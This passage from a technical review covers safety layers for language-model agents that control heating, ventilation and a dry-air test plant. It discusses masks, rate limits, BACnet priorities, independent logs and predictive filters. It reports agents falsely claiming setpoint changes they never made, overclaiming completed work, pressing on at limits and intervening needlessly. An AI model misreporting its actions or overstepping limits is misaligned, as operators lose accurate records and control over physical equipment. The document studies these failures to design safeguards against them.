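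With a *mask*, the model rules out some options and another algorithm chooses among the rest. Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control Framework Integrating Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, tested one in a simulator of a seven-zone office in Hebei, China. Each zone has a fan with four settings, from off to high, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible combinations for each decision, which is made every five minutes. The second algorithm, DQN, uses reinforcement learning. It tries combinations in the simulator and learns which ones keep people comfortable while using little energy, but it learns slowly because there are so many to try.

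Zhong and colleagues trained a small Llama model to generate the mask, using a log of over 9,000 readings from the real office in August 2021. For each moment in the log, they found the 50 most similar moments and allowed a fan setting if at least 5% of them (three or more) used it. The model learned to predict the allowed settings from recent temperatures, occupancy and fan settings. DQN then chose a combination from what the mask allowed.

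| Controller | Predicted share of dissatisfied occupants | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama model alone, without the extra training | 27.7% | 134.5 kWh |
| Best language model alone | 15.6% | 157.4 kWh |
| DQN alone | 12.0% | 157.1 kWh |
| DQN with the mask | 7.3% | 140.9 kWh |

Comfort standards usually accept up to 10% of occupants being dissatisfied, and only DQN with the mask stayed below that. It also used about 10% less energy than DQN alone. The mask helped even when a program picked combinations at random, without any learning. On a sample day, limiting the program to combinations the mask allowed cut energy use by 22% and lowered predicted dissatisfaction from 26.5% to 20.1%. All of these results come from the simulator and a comfort formula, with no real occupants.

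The mask removes most combinations of settings but restricts each zone only lightly. On a sample day it removed 81.6% of the combinations on average and left about 3,000. Removing just one setting in every zone would leave fewer, 3⁷ = 2,187. At its loosest the mask left 6,912, the number that remains when three zones lose one setting each and the other four lose none. The mask also treats each zone separately, so it can't allow high speed in any one room while forbidding it in all seven at once, as a limit on the building's total electrical load would require.

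The bigger safety problem is that the mask reflects what was common in that office, which may differ from what is safe. If people often switched off the fan in a hot room because of the noise, "off" stays available. If a room needs full fan speed on an exceptional day but only two of the 50 similar moments used it, the training labels exclude that setting. The log also covers only about two weeks of one summer, so it provides no information about heating. A mask that has to protect people would also need limits set by an engineer.

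The model has still less freedom if it can only pick from a list of approved controllers. *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control* describes a test of this in a simulated house, run by Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Every five minutes, four reinforcement-learning controllers each propose how hard the heat pump should heat or cool. The language model sees the proposals, the score each is expected to earn in the next step, the indoor temperature, and forecasts of prices and setpoints. It replies with the name of one controller and a short reason. The prompt gives temperatures in tenths of a degree. A model that misread them might pick the wrong controller, but it couldn't send a wrong temperature, because its reply has no field for one.

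The score rewards staying near the setpoint at low cost. Over ten simulated days, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 232.7, or 5.1% more than the 221.4 of the best single controller, PPO. When the two were compared on the same days, the average gain was 11.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 18.4. Smaller models did worse than PPO alone, with Mistral-7B averaging 208.4 and Llama-3.1-8B 204.5. In the results Demirel and colleagues report, their method consistently beats the single controllers only with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, although they state the claim without this restriction. They did not test a rule that always picks the proposal with the highest expected score. The prompt already contains those scores, so such a rule might achieve much of the gain without a language model.

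In a second version, the model mixes two proposals by giving them weights that add up to 1. A mix of two permitted commands always lies between them, so it stays in range. If two replies in a row fail the checks, PPO takes over. At one setting, none of Llama's replies was malformed JSON, yet PPO took over in 8.5% of decisions, or about two hours a day. Most likely the replies broke a rule that a check on format alone would miss, such as the requirement that the weights add up to 1.

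A menu is also only as safe as its worst option, because the model can pick that option every time. The weakest of the four controllers averaged 182.7 and varied far more from day to day than the others.

### A permitted "on" and a hot room

All these restrictions limit the command regardless of how the room responds. In Shioda and colleagues' simulated office, clipping kept every command within the actuators' ranges, but with gpt-oss-20b in control, the carbon dioxide level still reached 1,201 ppm, above the limit of 1,000. The mirror-coating machine's safety layer has the same limitation. According to *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, it "constrains the machine but has no model of the deposition process", so the researchers judge the finished coating separately.

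A heater on a smart plug shows the gap most clearly, because the command "on" contains no number to check. With no other source of heat, a room with its heater off settles at the outdoor temperature Tout, so the heat balance from the GRID example becomes

C · dT/dt = P · s − UA · (T − Tout)

where P is now the heater's power, UA is the room's heat loss per degree, and C is again the heat that warms it by one degree. Take a 1,500-watt heater, a loss of 50 watts per degree, a C of 1 megajoule per degree, and 10 °C outside. The room stops warming when it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, which happens when 50 × (T − 10) = 1,500, at 40 °C. If it starts at 20 °C, its temperature after a time t is

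T(t) = 40 − 20 · e^(−t/τ)

with a time constant τ = C/UA of 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. The room passes 24 °C after an hour and a quarter and 30 °C after about 3.9 hours. After a night of eight hours it is at 35 °C and still warming.

Solving the same equation for time gives the longest the heater may stay on before the room reaches a limit Tmax:

t_max = (C/UA) · ln[ (Tend − T0) / (Tend − Tmax) ]

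T0 is the starting temperature, and Tend is the temperature at which the room would settle, here 40 °C. For a limit of 24 °C, the heater may run for 74 minutes. If Tend is below the limit, the room never reaches it, so the formula isn't needed.

The result depends on the weather. On a day with 20 °C outside, or with sunshine that adds 500 watts, Tend rises to 50 °C and the 74 minutes shrink to 48. A more cautious limit ignores heat loss altogether:

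t_max = C · (Tmax − T0) / P

This gives 44 minutes, or 33 if P includes 500 watts of sunshine. As long as the room is warmer than the outdoors, heat losses can only slow the warming, so the cautious limit errs on the safe side. It doesn't require UA, but it does depend on C, which is hard to know for a furnished room. If the true C is half the assumed value, the safe time is also half as long.

The code should recalculate the time limit for each command from the room's current temperature. At 23 °C the first formula allows another 20 minutes, and at 24 °C it allows none. With a fixed limit of 74 minutes, an agent could send "on" again as soon as the time ran out, and the room would keep warming towards 40 °C. The timer also has to keep working if the agent's program crashes. Some smart plugs can run their own countdown, so it is better to set the timer there than in the program that sent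 the command.

A heater small enough to be safe without a timer on a mild day would not keep the room warm on a cold day. With 10 °C outside, a 700-watt heater could not warm this room above 24 °C, but at −5 °C outside it would hold the room at only 9 °C.

A command that gives a thermostat setpoint is safer than one that just says "on", because the thermostat turns the heat off when the room reaches the setpoint. Limiting the setpoint therefore limits the heating, provided the sensor works and is in the right room. It can't keep the sun or a second heater from warming the room further.

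### Where a range should come from

The ranges in these systems serve quite different purposes.

| Range | System | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor-air damper 5–60% open | Shioda and colleagues | Limits of the actuator command |
| Heating setpoint 12–23.25 °C, cooling setpoint 23.25–30 °C | *ThermoLLM* | Values the simulator accepts |
| Room temperature 25–27 °C | Shioda and colleagues | Comfort in a Tokyo office in summer |
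| Humidity setpoint 3–7% | Joo and Kim | Very dry air for a test chamber |

The range of settings a device can do or tolerate may be much wider than the range people need. ThermoLLM's simulator accepts a heating setpoint of 12 °C with a cooling setpoint of 30 °C, which would leave the equipment idle at any room temperature in between. This may be sensible for an empty office at night, but in an occupied bedroom, 12 °C is six degrees below WHO's minimum.

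Comfort ranges depend on assumptions about the occupant. The formula that Zhong and colleagues used predicts how warm or cold people feel on a scale where 0 is neutral, and standards accept −0.5 to +0.5. They assumed a relative humidity of 40%, light indoor clothing and the body heat of someone doing quiet office work. Those assumptions don't fit a baby in a sleeping bag or an ill person in bed. Even among office workers, the accepted range leaves about one in ten uncomfortable.

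Joo and Kim's humidity range suits their dry-air plant. If someone copied it to a nursery humidifier, the safety layer, working as designed, would accept a setpoint of 5% and refuse 40%, which is in the middle of the range the EPA recommends for homes.

One way to set a range for a real room is to list the health, comfort and equipment limits and keep only the values that satisfy all of them. For a nursery in winter, WHO's minimum of 18 °C and the National Health Service's range of 16–20 °C leave 18–20 °C, and ThermoLLM's heating range would not narrow it further. Adding the Tokyo office's range of 25–27 °C would leave no valid temperature. The code should then report the conflict to a person rather than choose which limit to drop. In this example, the person can easily resolve the conflict by dropping the office range, which does not apply to a nursery.

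The permitted setpoints should also leave a margin inside the room's limits. If an on/off thermostat lets the temperature swing by 1.1 °C and the sensor may be wrong by 0.3 °C either way, only about 0.3 °C of the nursery's two-degree range remains for the setpoint. This is a good reason to use a steadier controller, or a fixed setpoint that the agent can't change.

The allowed range should be set for a room and its current use. A range stored with a smart plug becomes wrong when somebody moves the heater from the test room to the nursery, and the plug cannot detect the move.

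## Limits over time and on write access, tested on a working plant

A check on a single command doesn't account for earlier commands. If a bedroom's permitted range is 18–24 °C, an agent could move the setpoint from one end to the other every minute, and every command would pass. To prevent this, the safety layer has to keep a history of accepted commands and compare each new command with that history.

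### Small steps that add up

The safety layer that Joo and Kim used on the Korean test plant has four limits of this kind:

- step size, or how far one command may move a setpoint
- waiting time between one change and the next
- hourly change, or how far the setpoint may move within an hour
- cumulative change, or how far it may move in total

Suppose the limits are 1 °C per step, ten minutes between steps, 2 °C an hour and 3 °C in total. Only the last figure comes from the plant. An agent that raises the setpoint as fast as these limits allow adds one degree immediately and another ten minutes later. The hourly limit then blocks it until an hour after the first step. It can then add a third degree, after which the cumulative limit blocks any further increase. With only the first two limits, it could have added 6 °C in the first hour.

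The cumulative limit matters most in a system that responds slowly. In the Korean chamber, which has a three-hour time constant, three one-degree steps ten minutes apart would eventually warm the air by about 0.5 °C, but only about a tenth of that warming would have happened half an hour after the first step. An agent that waits ten minutes between steps therefore can't see most of the effect of its earlier steps. It would have to wait about two hours to see half the effect of a single step.

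Designers can count cumulative change in two ways. If they add up every move regardless of direction, an agent that raises a setpoint by 2 °C and then lowers it by 1 °C has reached its 3 °C limit and can't lower it further, even if the room is too warm. If they count only the distance from the starting value, the agent can always return to that value, but it can also move the setpoint up and down all night. The second way seems safer, because the waiting time and the hourly limit already slow these swings.

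Conventional building controls have similar limits. For example, an addendum to Guideline 36, ASHRAE's collection of control sequences, limits how a controller adjusts the duct pressure that a supply fan maintains (ASHRAE, 2019). The controller waits five minutes after the fan starts and then changes the pressure setpoint once every two minutes. If no more than two terminal boxes are signaling for more air, it lowers the setpoint by 10 pascals. Otherwise it raises the setpoint by 15 pascals for each box beyond two, up to 37 pascals at a time. Thirty increases of 37 pascals would add 1,110 pascals in an hour, so the sequence also needs a maximum pressure.

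Waiting times can also be too long. Some air handlers have an array of small fans that start in stages, and the guideline's default delay between stages used to be 15 minutes. ASHRAE (2026) reduced it to five minutes because a system with many stages could take hours to reach the number of stages it needed. The shorter delay had been stable in tests in several buildings.

Even with these limits, a sequence of permitted commands can do damage. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, let language models change the setpoints of a simulated chemical plant. Fixed code limited the step size, the time between changes and the number of actions, and simulated the effect of each action separately. The plant tripped in three of 156 runs. In one of them, the ordinary controllers could have handled the disturbance alone, but GLM-5.2,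 a large open-weight model, took five permitted actions in under six hours. Together, these actions set off a slow oscillation that drained a vessel about seven hours after the last action, and an interlock stopped the plant. Alhazmi writes that the checks refused nothing in any of the three runs, although another passage counts two refusals in one of them.

The models also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where the right decision was to do nothing. Alhazmi recommends a rule in code that blocks commands whenever the plant is expected to stay within its limits without them. A building agent could use the same rule, since many rooms that are slightly too warm at noon cool down by themselves.

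### Switching on and off

A relay has no step size, so designers limit how soon it may switch again. An example in a manual from the controller manufacturer WAGO sets a *minimum on time* of 300 seconds and a *minimum off time* of 600 seconds. A full cycle takes at least 15 minutes, so the device can start at most four times an hour.

Ehsan and colleagues left five minutes between interventions, which allows at most 288 a day, so their daily cap of 1,000 is never reached. If the ten-minute stabilisation window must also finish before the next intervention, the maximum is 144. A daily cap would add protection only if it were lower than the maximum these timing rules already impose.

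At one command every five minutes, an agent that alternates "on" and "off" starts a device six times an hour. A resistance heater can usually withstand this, but a compressor may not. The number of commands is also a poor measure of how much a heater warms a room, since one "on" that is never followed by an "off" can do more harm than a hundred short tests. A limit on the hours a heater runs each day would be better.

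### When the agent stops sending commands

If an agent's program crashes just after switching on a heater, the heater may stay on indefinitely. One remedy is to give every command an expiry time, after which the device returns to its normal control unless the agent renews it. *ThermoLLM* does something similar by applying each setpoint for only 15 minutes. In the earlier example of a bedroom at 20 °C with a 1,500-watt heater, a 15-minute expiry would limit the warming after a crash to about 0.9 °C.

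VOLTTRON is an open-source platform for programs that control buildings. According to its documentation page *Actuator Agent*, a program can reserve a device for a block of time, such as 16:00 to 16:20, and loses its reserved access when the block ends. Returning the device to its default state takes a separate request, so a designer shouldn't assume that the last value is cleared when the reservation ends. By default, programs can also write to a device without a reservation if no other program has reserved it.

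The other feature is a *heartbeat*. Every 60 seconds, VOLTTRON switches a chosen point on the device between 0 and 1. If the switching stops, the device should ignore VOLTTRON's earlier commands and resume normal operation, but somebody has to program it to do so. The heartbeat shows only that VOLTTRON is running, so if the language model's program crashes and VOLTTRON doesn't, the heartbeat continues and the heater stays on. An expiry time on each command covers this case.

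The designer also has to choose what happens when a command expires. A portable heater should switch off, but central heating in winter should return to its thermostat and schedule, because switching it off could leave the house cold and freeze the pipes. Expiry doesn't protect against an agent that keeps renewing a bad command, so the limits on total change and running time are still necessary.

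### Sixteen levels for one point

An agent is rarely the only one that can write to a point. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* gives the example of a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician with competing commands for the same equipment. BACnet, a widely used communication protocol for buildings, resolves such conflicts with a *priority array*, a set of 16 slots for each point that accepts commands this way, with level 1 the highest. Each write puts a value in one slot, and the point takes its value from the highest filled slot. Writing NULL empties a slot, and if all 16 are empty, the point takes a preset default.

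*Command prioritization*, a page from the controller maker Beckhoff, lists the standard uses of the priority levels. Levels 1 and 2 are for life safety, level 5 for critical equipment control, level 6 for minimum on and off times, and level 8 for a human operator. Most of the others are free. In Beckhoff's building software, ordinary control programs use level 15 by default. An agent at level 14 would override such a program, and control would return to the program when the agent emptied its slot.

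The following invented example uses those levels for a duct heater. The ordinary program holds "off" at level 15 throughout.

| Time | Event | Level 5: protection | Level 8: operator | Level 14: agent | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Agent writes "on" | Empty | Empty | On | On |
| 9:20 | Operator writes "off" | Empty | Off | On | Off |
| 9:40 | Agent writes "on" again | Empty | Off | On | Off |
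| 11:00 | Operator empties level 8 | Empty | Empty | On | On |
| 11:30 | Airflow fails and protection writes "off" | Off | Empty | On | Off |
| 11:45 | Airflow returns and protection empties level 5 | Empty | Empty | On | On |
| 12:00 | Agent empties level 14 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Off |

The operator and the protection each override the agent, as they should. But at 11:00 the heater restarts on a command the agent sent 80 minutes earlier, when the room may already be warm enough. The priority array ranks commands by level, regardless of their age, so it works best with an expiry time that clears the agent's slot.

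The sender sets the level in a field of the write message. If the agent controlled this field, it could write at level 1 and override both the operator and the protection, so fixed code should set the level for every command from the agent. The agent also needs its own level because, as Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains, when two devices write at the same level, the later command replaces the earlier one. An agent that shared the operator's level could overwrite the operator's "off" command, and emptying the slot would cancel the operator's command along with its own.

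Level 6 enforces the minimum times. In WAGO's example, when the output changes state, the controller writes the new state at level 6 and keeps it there until the minimum time is up. Commands at levels 7 to 16, including those from the operator and the agent, have to wait until then. Commands at levels 1 to 5 take effect at once, so a minimum on-time can't stop the protection from switching off an overheating machine.

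### A plant that makes very dry air

The Korean plant where Joo and Kim tested their limits is the same type that dries the air in battery factories. *Automated generation of experimentally validated digital twins* (Joo, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts such air conditioning at around 43% of the energy used to make battery cells.

The plant cools incoming air, mixes it with air returning from the chamber, and passes the mixture through a rotating wheel that absorbs moisture. The air that leaves the wheel is so dry that frost would form only at about −40 °C. The plant heats about a third of this air to 130 °C and sends it back through another part of the wheel to drive out the moisture. The rest passes a chilled-water coil, four 2.5-kilowatt heaters and a humidifier on its way to the chamber. Several research groups use the plant every day, so other people's experiments can affect the starting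 conditions of a run.

Every command from the agent went through the same safety layer, which made four checks in order:

1. Is this setpoint on the list for the current run?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person written to the plant recently?
4. Does the change meet the plant's own rules for automated changes, which set absolute limits, a step size, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time?

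If the command passed, the code wrote the value, read it back and recorded the result. It recorded refused commands too. The third check protects an operator's recent decision, much as level 8 does in BACnet.

In eight of the 14 live runs, the agent had to make the air slightly less dry by raising the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. At 20 °C, air with a dew point in that range has a relative humidity of roughly 3 to 5%. The agent could change only the humidity setpoint, between 3% and 7%. In the other six runs, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C and could change only the supply-air temperature setpoint, between 15 and 21 °C. Any rise between 0.3 and 0.9 °C counted as success.

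The agent had to learn from refusals which setpoint it was allowed to change and within what limits. Every ten minutes, a program prompted it to continue. The run ended when the agent declared the task complete, when time ran out, after five refusals in a row, or when one of the plant's safety rules stopped it. The program then restored the original setpoint.

GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters, ran both tasks. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol ran only the dew-point task.

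### What the agents knew about the plant

In some runs, the prompt included a 45,000-character description of the plant's sensors, equipment and past problems. In others, the agent had to look up the same kind of information with tools. Agents reached the target band equally often either way, but an earlier test with the plant's records found larger differences.

In that test, four open-weight models did nine reading and diagnosis tasks. Adding the description to the names, units and quality flags raised the share of trials in which they avoided the most tempting mistake from 60.5% to 80.2% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 3 to 38 percentage points). With the description, even the smallest model (9 billion parameters) scored higher overall than GLM-5.2 did without it. Much of the gain came from three tasks whose answers were in the description, where the models did 45 to 70 points better.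 In two diagnosis tasks that the description didn't cover, the changes were +13 and −3 points.

The models seldom searched for information missing from the prompt. They searched the operators' journal in only 4 of the 80 diagnosis trials where they could. In one task, the plant's drying unit was oscillating, and the journal explained that switching it from automatic to manual mode would fix this. The models got full marks for naming the fix when this lesson was in the prompt, but only 41% when it was only in the journal. Building operators should put any lesson or limit that an agent must know in the prompt, and fixed code should still enforce the limits.

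### Twelve successes and 25 refusals

The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded, and once the dew point entered the band, it stayed there until the run ended. Joo and Kim used a 30-minute moving average, so a single stray reading could not count as a success. The plant's dew-point sensors are accurate only to within 2 °C, so the true value may have been outside the band even when the reading was inside it.

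The dew-point task was also easy. In one run, GLM-5.2 raised the humidity setpoint to 6% and left it there, so a one-line program that did the same would have succeeded that night. The runs are good evidence that an agent can find a suitable setpoint by trying values and adjusting when one is refused. Joo and Kim did not compare the agent with a conventional program, so the runs don't show that it controls the plant better than one.

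In the temperature task, four of six runs reached the band, 57 to 65 minutes after the first command. The other two began on weekdays, after other researchers' experiments had warmed the chamber. In one, the agent issued no commands for about three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes because of five refusals in a row, so neither run shows whether the target was reachable.

The cumulative limit made this task harder. The chamber warms only slightly for each degree of setpoint increase, so even the full permitted range of 6 °C could produce a rise of only about 1 °C. The 3 °C cumulative limit cut this to about 0.5 °C, which was enough to enter the band but probably not enough to reach the 0.6 °C rise the agent had to aim for. An agent pursuing the stated goal therefore had a reason to keep requesting setpoint increases.

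The successful temperature runs were also faster than these figures predict. With a three-hour time constant, a 3 °C change in the setpoint should warm the chamber by at most 0.17 °C in the first hour, and a 0.3 °C rise should take at least two hours. Either the chamber responds faster at first than a simple exponential predicts, or it was already warming for another reason. Comparison runs without commands would show how much of the warming the agents caused.

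The 25 refusals, out of 61 commands, had these reasons.

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint, not allowed in the run | 11 |
| Drying-wheel setpoint, not allowed in the run | 3 |
| Fan setpoint, not allowed in the run | 1 |
| Cumulative limit exceeded | 9 |
| Step too large | 1 |

The 11 chilled-water commands were reasonable guesses, since the plant's documentation advises adjusting that setpoint together with the supply-air temperature. The more an agent knows about how a plant's parts work together, the more setpoints it may try to change. Telling the agent which setpoint it could change would probably have prevented most of the first 15 refusals, so the total number of refusals does not measure how often an agent breaks rules it has been given. The agent's behavior at the cumulative limit is better evidence of that, because in one run it kept asking for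 changes after reaching the limit, until the program stopped the run.

During the runs, every setpoint change went through the safety layer. This is the most useful result for designers of such systems, although it does not show how many of the 25 refused commands would have done harm. Some checks also remain untested. Nobody else wrote to the plant during a run, so the check for recent human commands was never triggered, and the hourly limit and the waiting time caused no refusals.

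### Changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. The most striking case was the temperature run mentioned earlier, in which it falsely reported five changes in 3 hours and 10 minutes. With one prompt every ten minutes, it had about 19 chances to act. Anyone who read only its responses would have thought that the run was going well and that read-backs had confirmed four of the five changes.

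Joo and Kim also had two language models, gpt-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, judge how many of the agents' factual claims had support. For each response, the judges compared the claims with the prompt and the tool outputs from the same turn.

| Runs | Share of claims without support, by run |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, all runs | 24–68% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 4–19% |
| GLM-5.2 with lookup tools, no readings in the prompt | 47–59% |
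| GLM-5.2 with lookup tools, current readings in the prompt | 31–38% |

An unsupported claim may still be true, for example when an agent correctly repeats a temperature from ten minutes earlier without reading it again. The main judge, gpt-5.6-sol, also assessed its own runs, but the two judges' figures for each run agreed closely, so bias in its own favour is a less likely explanation for its results. A simpler explanation is that gpt-5.6-sol read the plant's data in every turn, while GLM-5.2 often described the plant without checking it.

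Putting current readings in the prompt seems to help, but the evidence is limited. Joo and Kim tried it in only two runs, which were shorter than the others. In those runs the program also asked again whenever the agent answered without using a tool, so either change could explain the improvement. Even in those runs, about a third of the claims had no support.

Asking the model to state whether a reading succeeded may also help. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models tools that always returned unusable results. In 14.1% of responses, the models asserted a value that the results didn't support, or declined to answer by citing a made-up policy or limitation. Requiring them to begin with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" cut this rate to 0.87%. In a building, the code that reads the sensor can already detect whether the reading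 succeeded, so it could add that line.

A model that reports accurately in one setting may not do so in another. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and checked which ones they had opened. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The second figure was 95% for gpt-5.6-sol and 65% for GLM-5.3, a newer version of the model that did worse on the plant. These agents worked with software files rather than heating equipment, but the result is a good reason not to rely on gpt-5.6-sol's better record in a few plant runs.

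### A record from outside the model

An accurate log has to come from the code that sends the commands and from the equipment, because a model can write "setpoint confirmed at 18 °C" without having sent or read anything. Each kind of available evidence confirms something different.

| Evidence | What it confirms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reply from the network | The device processed the write | A higher-priority command still in force |
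| Read-back of the setpoint | The controller stored the value | A broken heater, or a later change |
| Feedback from the equipment | The relay or fan changed state | Little or no effect on the room |
| Separate room sensor | Conditions in the room changed | The cause of the change |

A network reply that a command succeeded does not prove that the equipment changed. *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (Verush, 2026) reports an example from a test on a Siemens controller in Switzerland in April 2026. Verush wrote a brightness of 50 to a lighting point at priority level 8, and the software returned "Property was updated". But the point already held a value of 100 at level 2, which takes precedence under BACnet's rules, so the new value could not affect the light while the level 2 command remained. An agent that received only the reply could honestly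 but wrongly report that it had dimmed the light.

Reading the point again would have shown the value in force. When a program sets a single point, VOLTTRON returns that value, which may differ from the one requested with some drivers, including Modbus. When a program sets several points at once, VOLTTRON returns only a list of errors, so the program has to read the values separately.

The next step is to check that the equipment did what it was told. Chipkin's *What the Binary Output Object Is* describes an optional BACnet property that holds the sensed state of an on/off device, so a program can compare that state with the command. Other optional properties record who wrote each command and when. Not every device has these properties. Without them, a power meter on the heater can show whether it is running, but not who sent the command.

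A single read-back just after a write can also go out of date, for example if somebody changes the setpoint a minute later. A server at the Korean plant logs every point about every 15 seconds, whether or not an agent is running. Joo and Kim used this log and the safety layer's log of accepted and refused commands to discover the five changes that never happened. The agent should not be able to edit either log.

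The safety layer could also compare the agent's responses with its own log during a run. If the agent reports a new setpoint and the log has no matching command, the safety layer could alert an operator or hand control to the fallback controller. In the run with no commands for over three hours, it could have done so at the first false report.

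## Predicting a command's effect before sending it

To stop a command that would overheat a room, the safety layer has to predict how the room will respond, because logs can be used to detect overheating only after it happens. In the earlier example, a 1,500-watt heater warms a room with a time constant of about 5.6 hours while it is 10 °C outside. Suppose this room is at 24.8 °C and the agent asks for two more hours of heating. The command has the right format, names a permitted device and breaks no limit on switching, but the heat-balance equation predicts that the room would reach 29.4 °C, just below the 30 °C at the top of GRID's range.

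### Running the command in a simulator

This calculation is a very simple *rollout*, a simulated run that predicts a command's effect. A program copies the latest readings into a model of the building, applies the command in the model and runs it forward in time. If a predicted temperature, humidity or carbon dioxide level passes its limit, the program blocks the real command.

One equation is enough for one room and one heater, but larger systems need a model of the shared equipment, because a command meant for one room can affect others. *Safe Policy Search with Gaussian Process Models* (2017) gives a simulated example in which two rooms share an air supply. One room starts at 15 °C and has to reach 20 °C, while the other starts at 20 °C and must stay below 20.5 °C. Heating the cold room rapidly pushes the other room over its limit, which a check on the cold room alone would miss.

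The program also has to assume how the equipment will run after the command ends. Shioda and colleagues built a simulator that can save its complete state and restart from it. They applied each candidate command for five minutes, then let TD3, a controller they had trained by trial and error in the same simulator, run the equipment until 18:00. They kept the weather and occupancy identical across runs, so any difference in the results came from those five minutes. Each run took 0.88 seconds on average, well under the five minutes between decisions.

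They used these rollouts to score commands for training rather than to block them. The score combines temperature, carbon dioxide and electricity use, so a command can score well and still break a limit. With their weights, letting carbon dioxide rise from 950 to 1,050 ppm lowers the score as much as using an extra 2.4 kilowatts. A command that allowed this rise but saved 3 kilowatts would therefore score higher, despite breaking the 1,000 ppm limit. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that, in general, penalties of this kind don't guarantee that limits are met at any single step. A safety check should compare each predicted reading with its own limit.

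### The closest safe command

Refusing the two hours of heating outright would be wasteful if a slightly shorter run were safe. A *predictive safety filter* looks for the safe command closest to the one proposed. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one for controllers that learn by trial and error. The filter doesn't depend on how the proposal came about, so it could also check a person's commands or a language model's. At each step it solves this problem:

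minimise ‖u₀ − u_model‖²

subject to, for each step i of the plan:

- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), so the states follow the simulator's predictions
- every state xᵢ stays within the room's limits
- every command uᵢ is one the equipment permits
- the last state, x_N, is in a safe set, where a known fallback controller can keep the room within its limits

Here u_model is the model's command, u₀ is the command the filter will send, and f is the simulator. The expression ‖u₀ − u_model‖² squares the change to each actuator and sums the squares. If the model's command meets all the conditions, the smallest possible change is zero, so the filter sends the command unchanged. With several actuators, the designer has to put them on comparable scales, or a one-degree setpoint change will count the same as moving a damper from fully closed to fully open.

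The last condition rules out commands that keep the room within its limits at first but leave too little time to prevent a breach. In the earlier classroom, carbon dioxide rises by 37.5 ppm a minute with the fan off. Suppose the limit is 1,500 ppm, the level is 1,250 ppm, and the agent proposes stopping the fan for five minutes. The forecast level at the end of the stop is about 1,440 ppm, which is within the limit. But if the damper then takes two minutes to reopen, the level reaches about 1,510 ppm before fresh air arrives. The filter would therefore reject the five-minute stop but allow a shorter one.

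Each solution contains a whole plan, but the filter sends only the first command and then solves the problem again with new readings. If it finds no solution, it continues with the previous plan. That plan ends in the safe set, where the fallback controller takes over.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a simpler related method, *model predictive shielding*. It simulates the proposed command followed by one fixed backup controller, such as five minutes of the agent's command and then several hours of the ordinary thermostat, rather than searching for a plan. Shielding is easier to build because most buildings already have a backup controller, but it blocks some commands that a better plan could have made safe.

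Sometimes no command is safe, for example when the sun has already heated the room to 31 °C. The filter's conditions then have no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second calculation for this case, which allows the limits to be exceeded at a penalty. This calculation always has a solution, and it steers the system back to states in which the original filter works.

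Anyone buying or building such a filter should check which limits it enforces. The one in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) ensures that a building meets a commitment about its energy use, such as using less during a peak. It divides the remaining energy budget by the remaining time and caps the heating accordingly. If 6 kilowatt-hours remain for two hours, the average is 3 kilowatts. The cap loosens when the risk to comfort is high, but the filter does not guarantee the room temperature.

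### Leaving room for error

A forecast of 29.4 °C with a possible error of 1 °C means that the room could reach 30.4 °C, so the command fails a check against a 30 °C limit. Equivalently, the filter can subtract the error from the limit and keep the forecast below 29 °C. It would then shorten the heating from two hours to about 1 hour 48 minutes or, if the heater's power were adjustable, keep the two hours and reduce the power to about 95%. Without this margin for error, the heater could run for 2 hours 20 minutes.

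Errors usually grow with the length of the forecast. If the model leaves out 500 watts of sunshine, it underestimates the room's temperature by 0.4 °C after 15 minutes and by 3 °C after two hours. A fixed margin of 1 °C would cover the first error but fall far short of the second. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits more for later steps. Commands that expire after 15 minutes also help, because the filter can start again from a fresh reading.

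The margin should be based on the largest errors, rather than the average error, in past forecasts for the same building and the same length of time. Published results often don't include these errors. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite one controller that affected comfort by less than 0.5 °C, another that stayed within 1.2 °C of its setpoints, and a third that kept predicted dissatisfaction below 10%. None of these figures alone gives the chance of a room passing 30 °C. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues recommend stating the permitted limits and reporting violations in the same terms as the guarantee.

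A model's past accuracy can also be misleading. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid. If a thermostat has held a room at 21 °C all winter, a model that always predicts 21 °C will have been accurate, but it cannot predict what two hours of full heating would do.

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, tested forecasts on a real miniature greenhouse of about 0.15 cubic metres with a 100-watt heater and a fan. In one set-up, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested several heater and fan settings, tried them on a prediction model, and used the results to choose what to send to the equipment. The researchers also tested the prediction models separately on three temperature profiles, after training them first on data from 21.8 to 36.9 °C and then on data that stopped at 29.7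 °C.

All three models that learned from data did worse after the narrower training, even though two of the test profiles went no higher than 30.3 °C. Errors rose most sharply on a profile where the heater stayed off for long periods, a pattern with few examples in the training data. So the training data should cover the right temperatures and also include commands similar to those the model will have to check.

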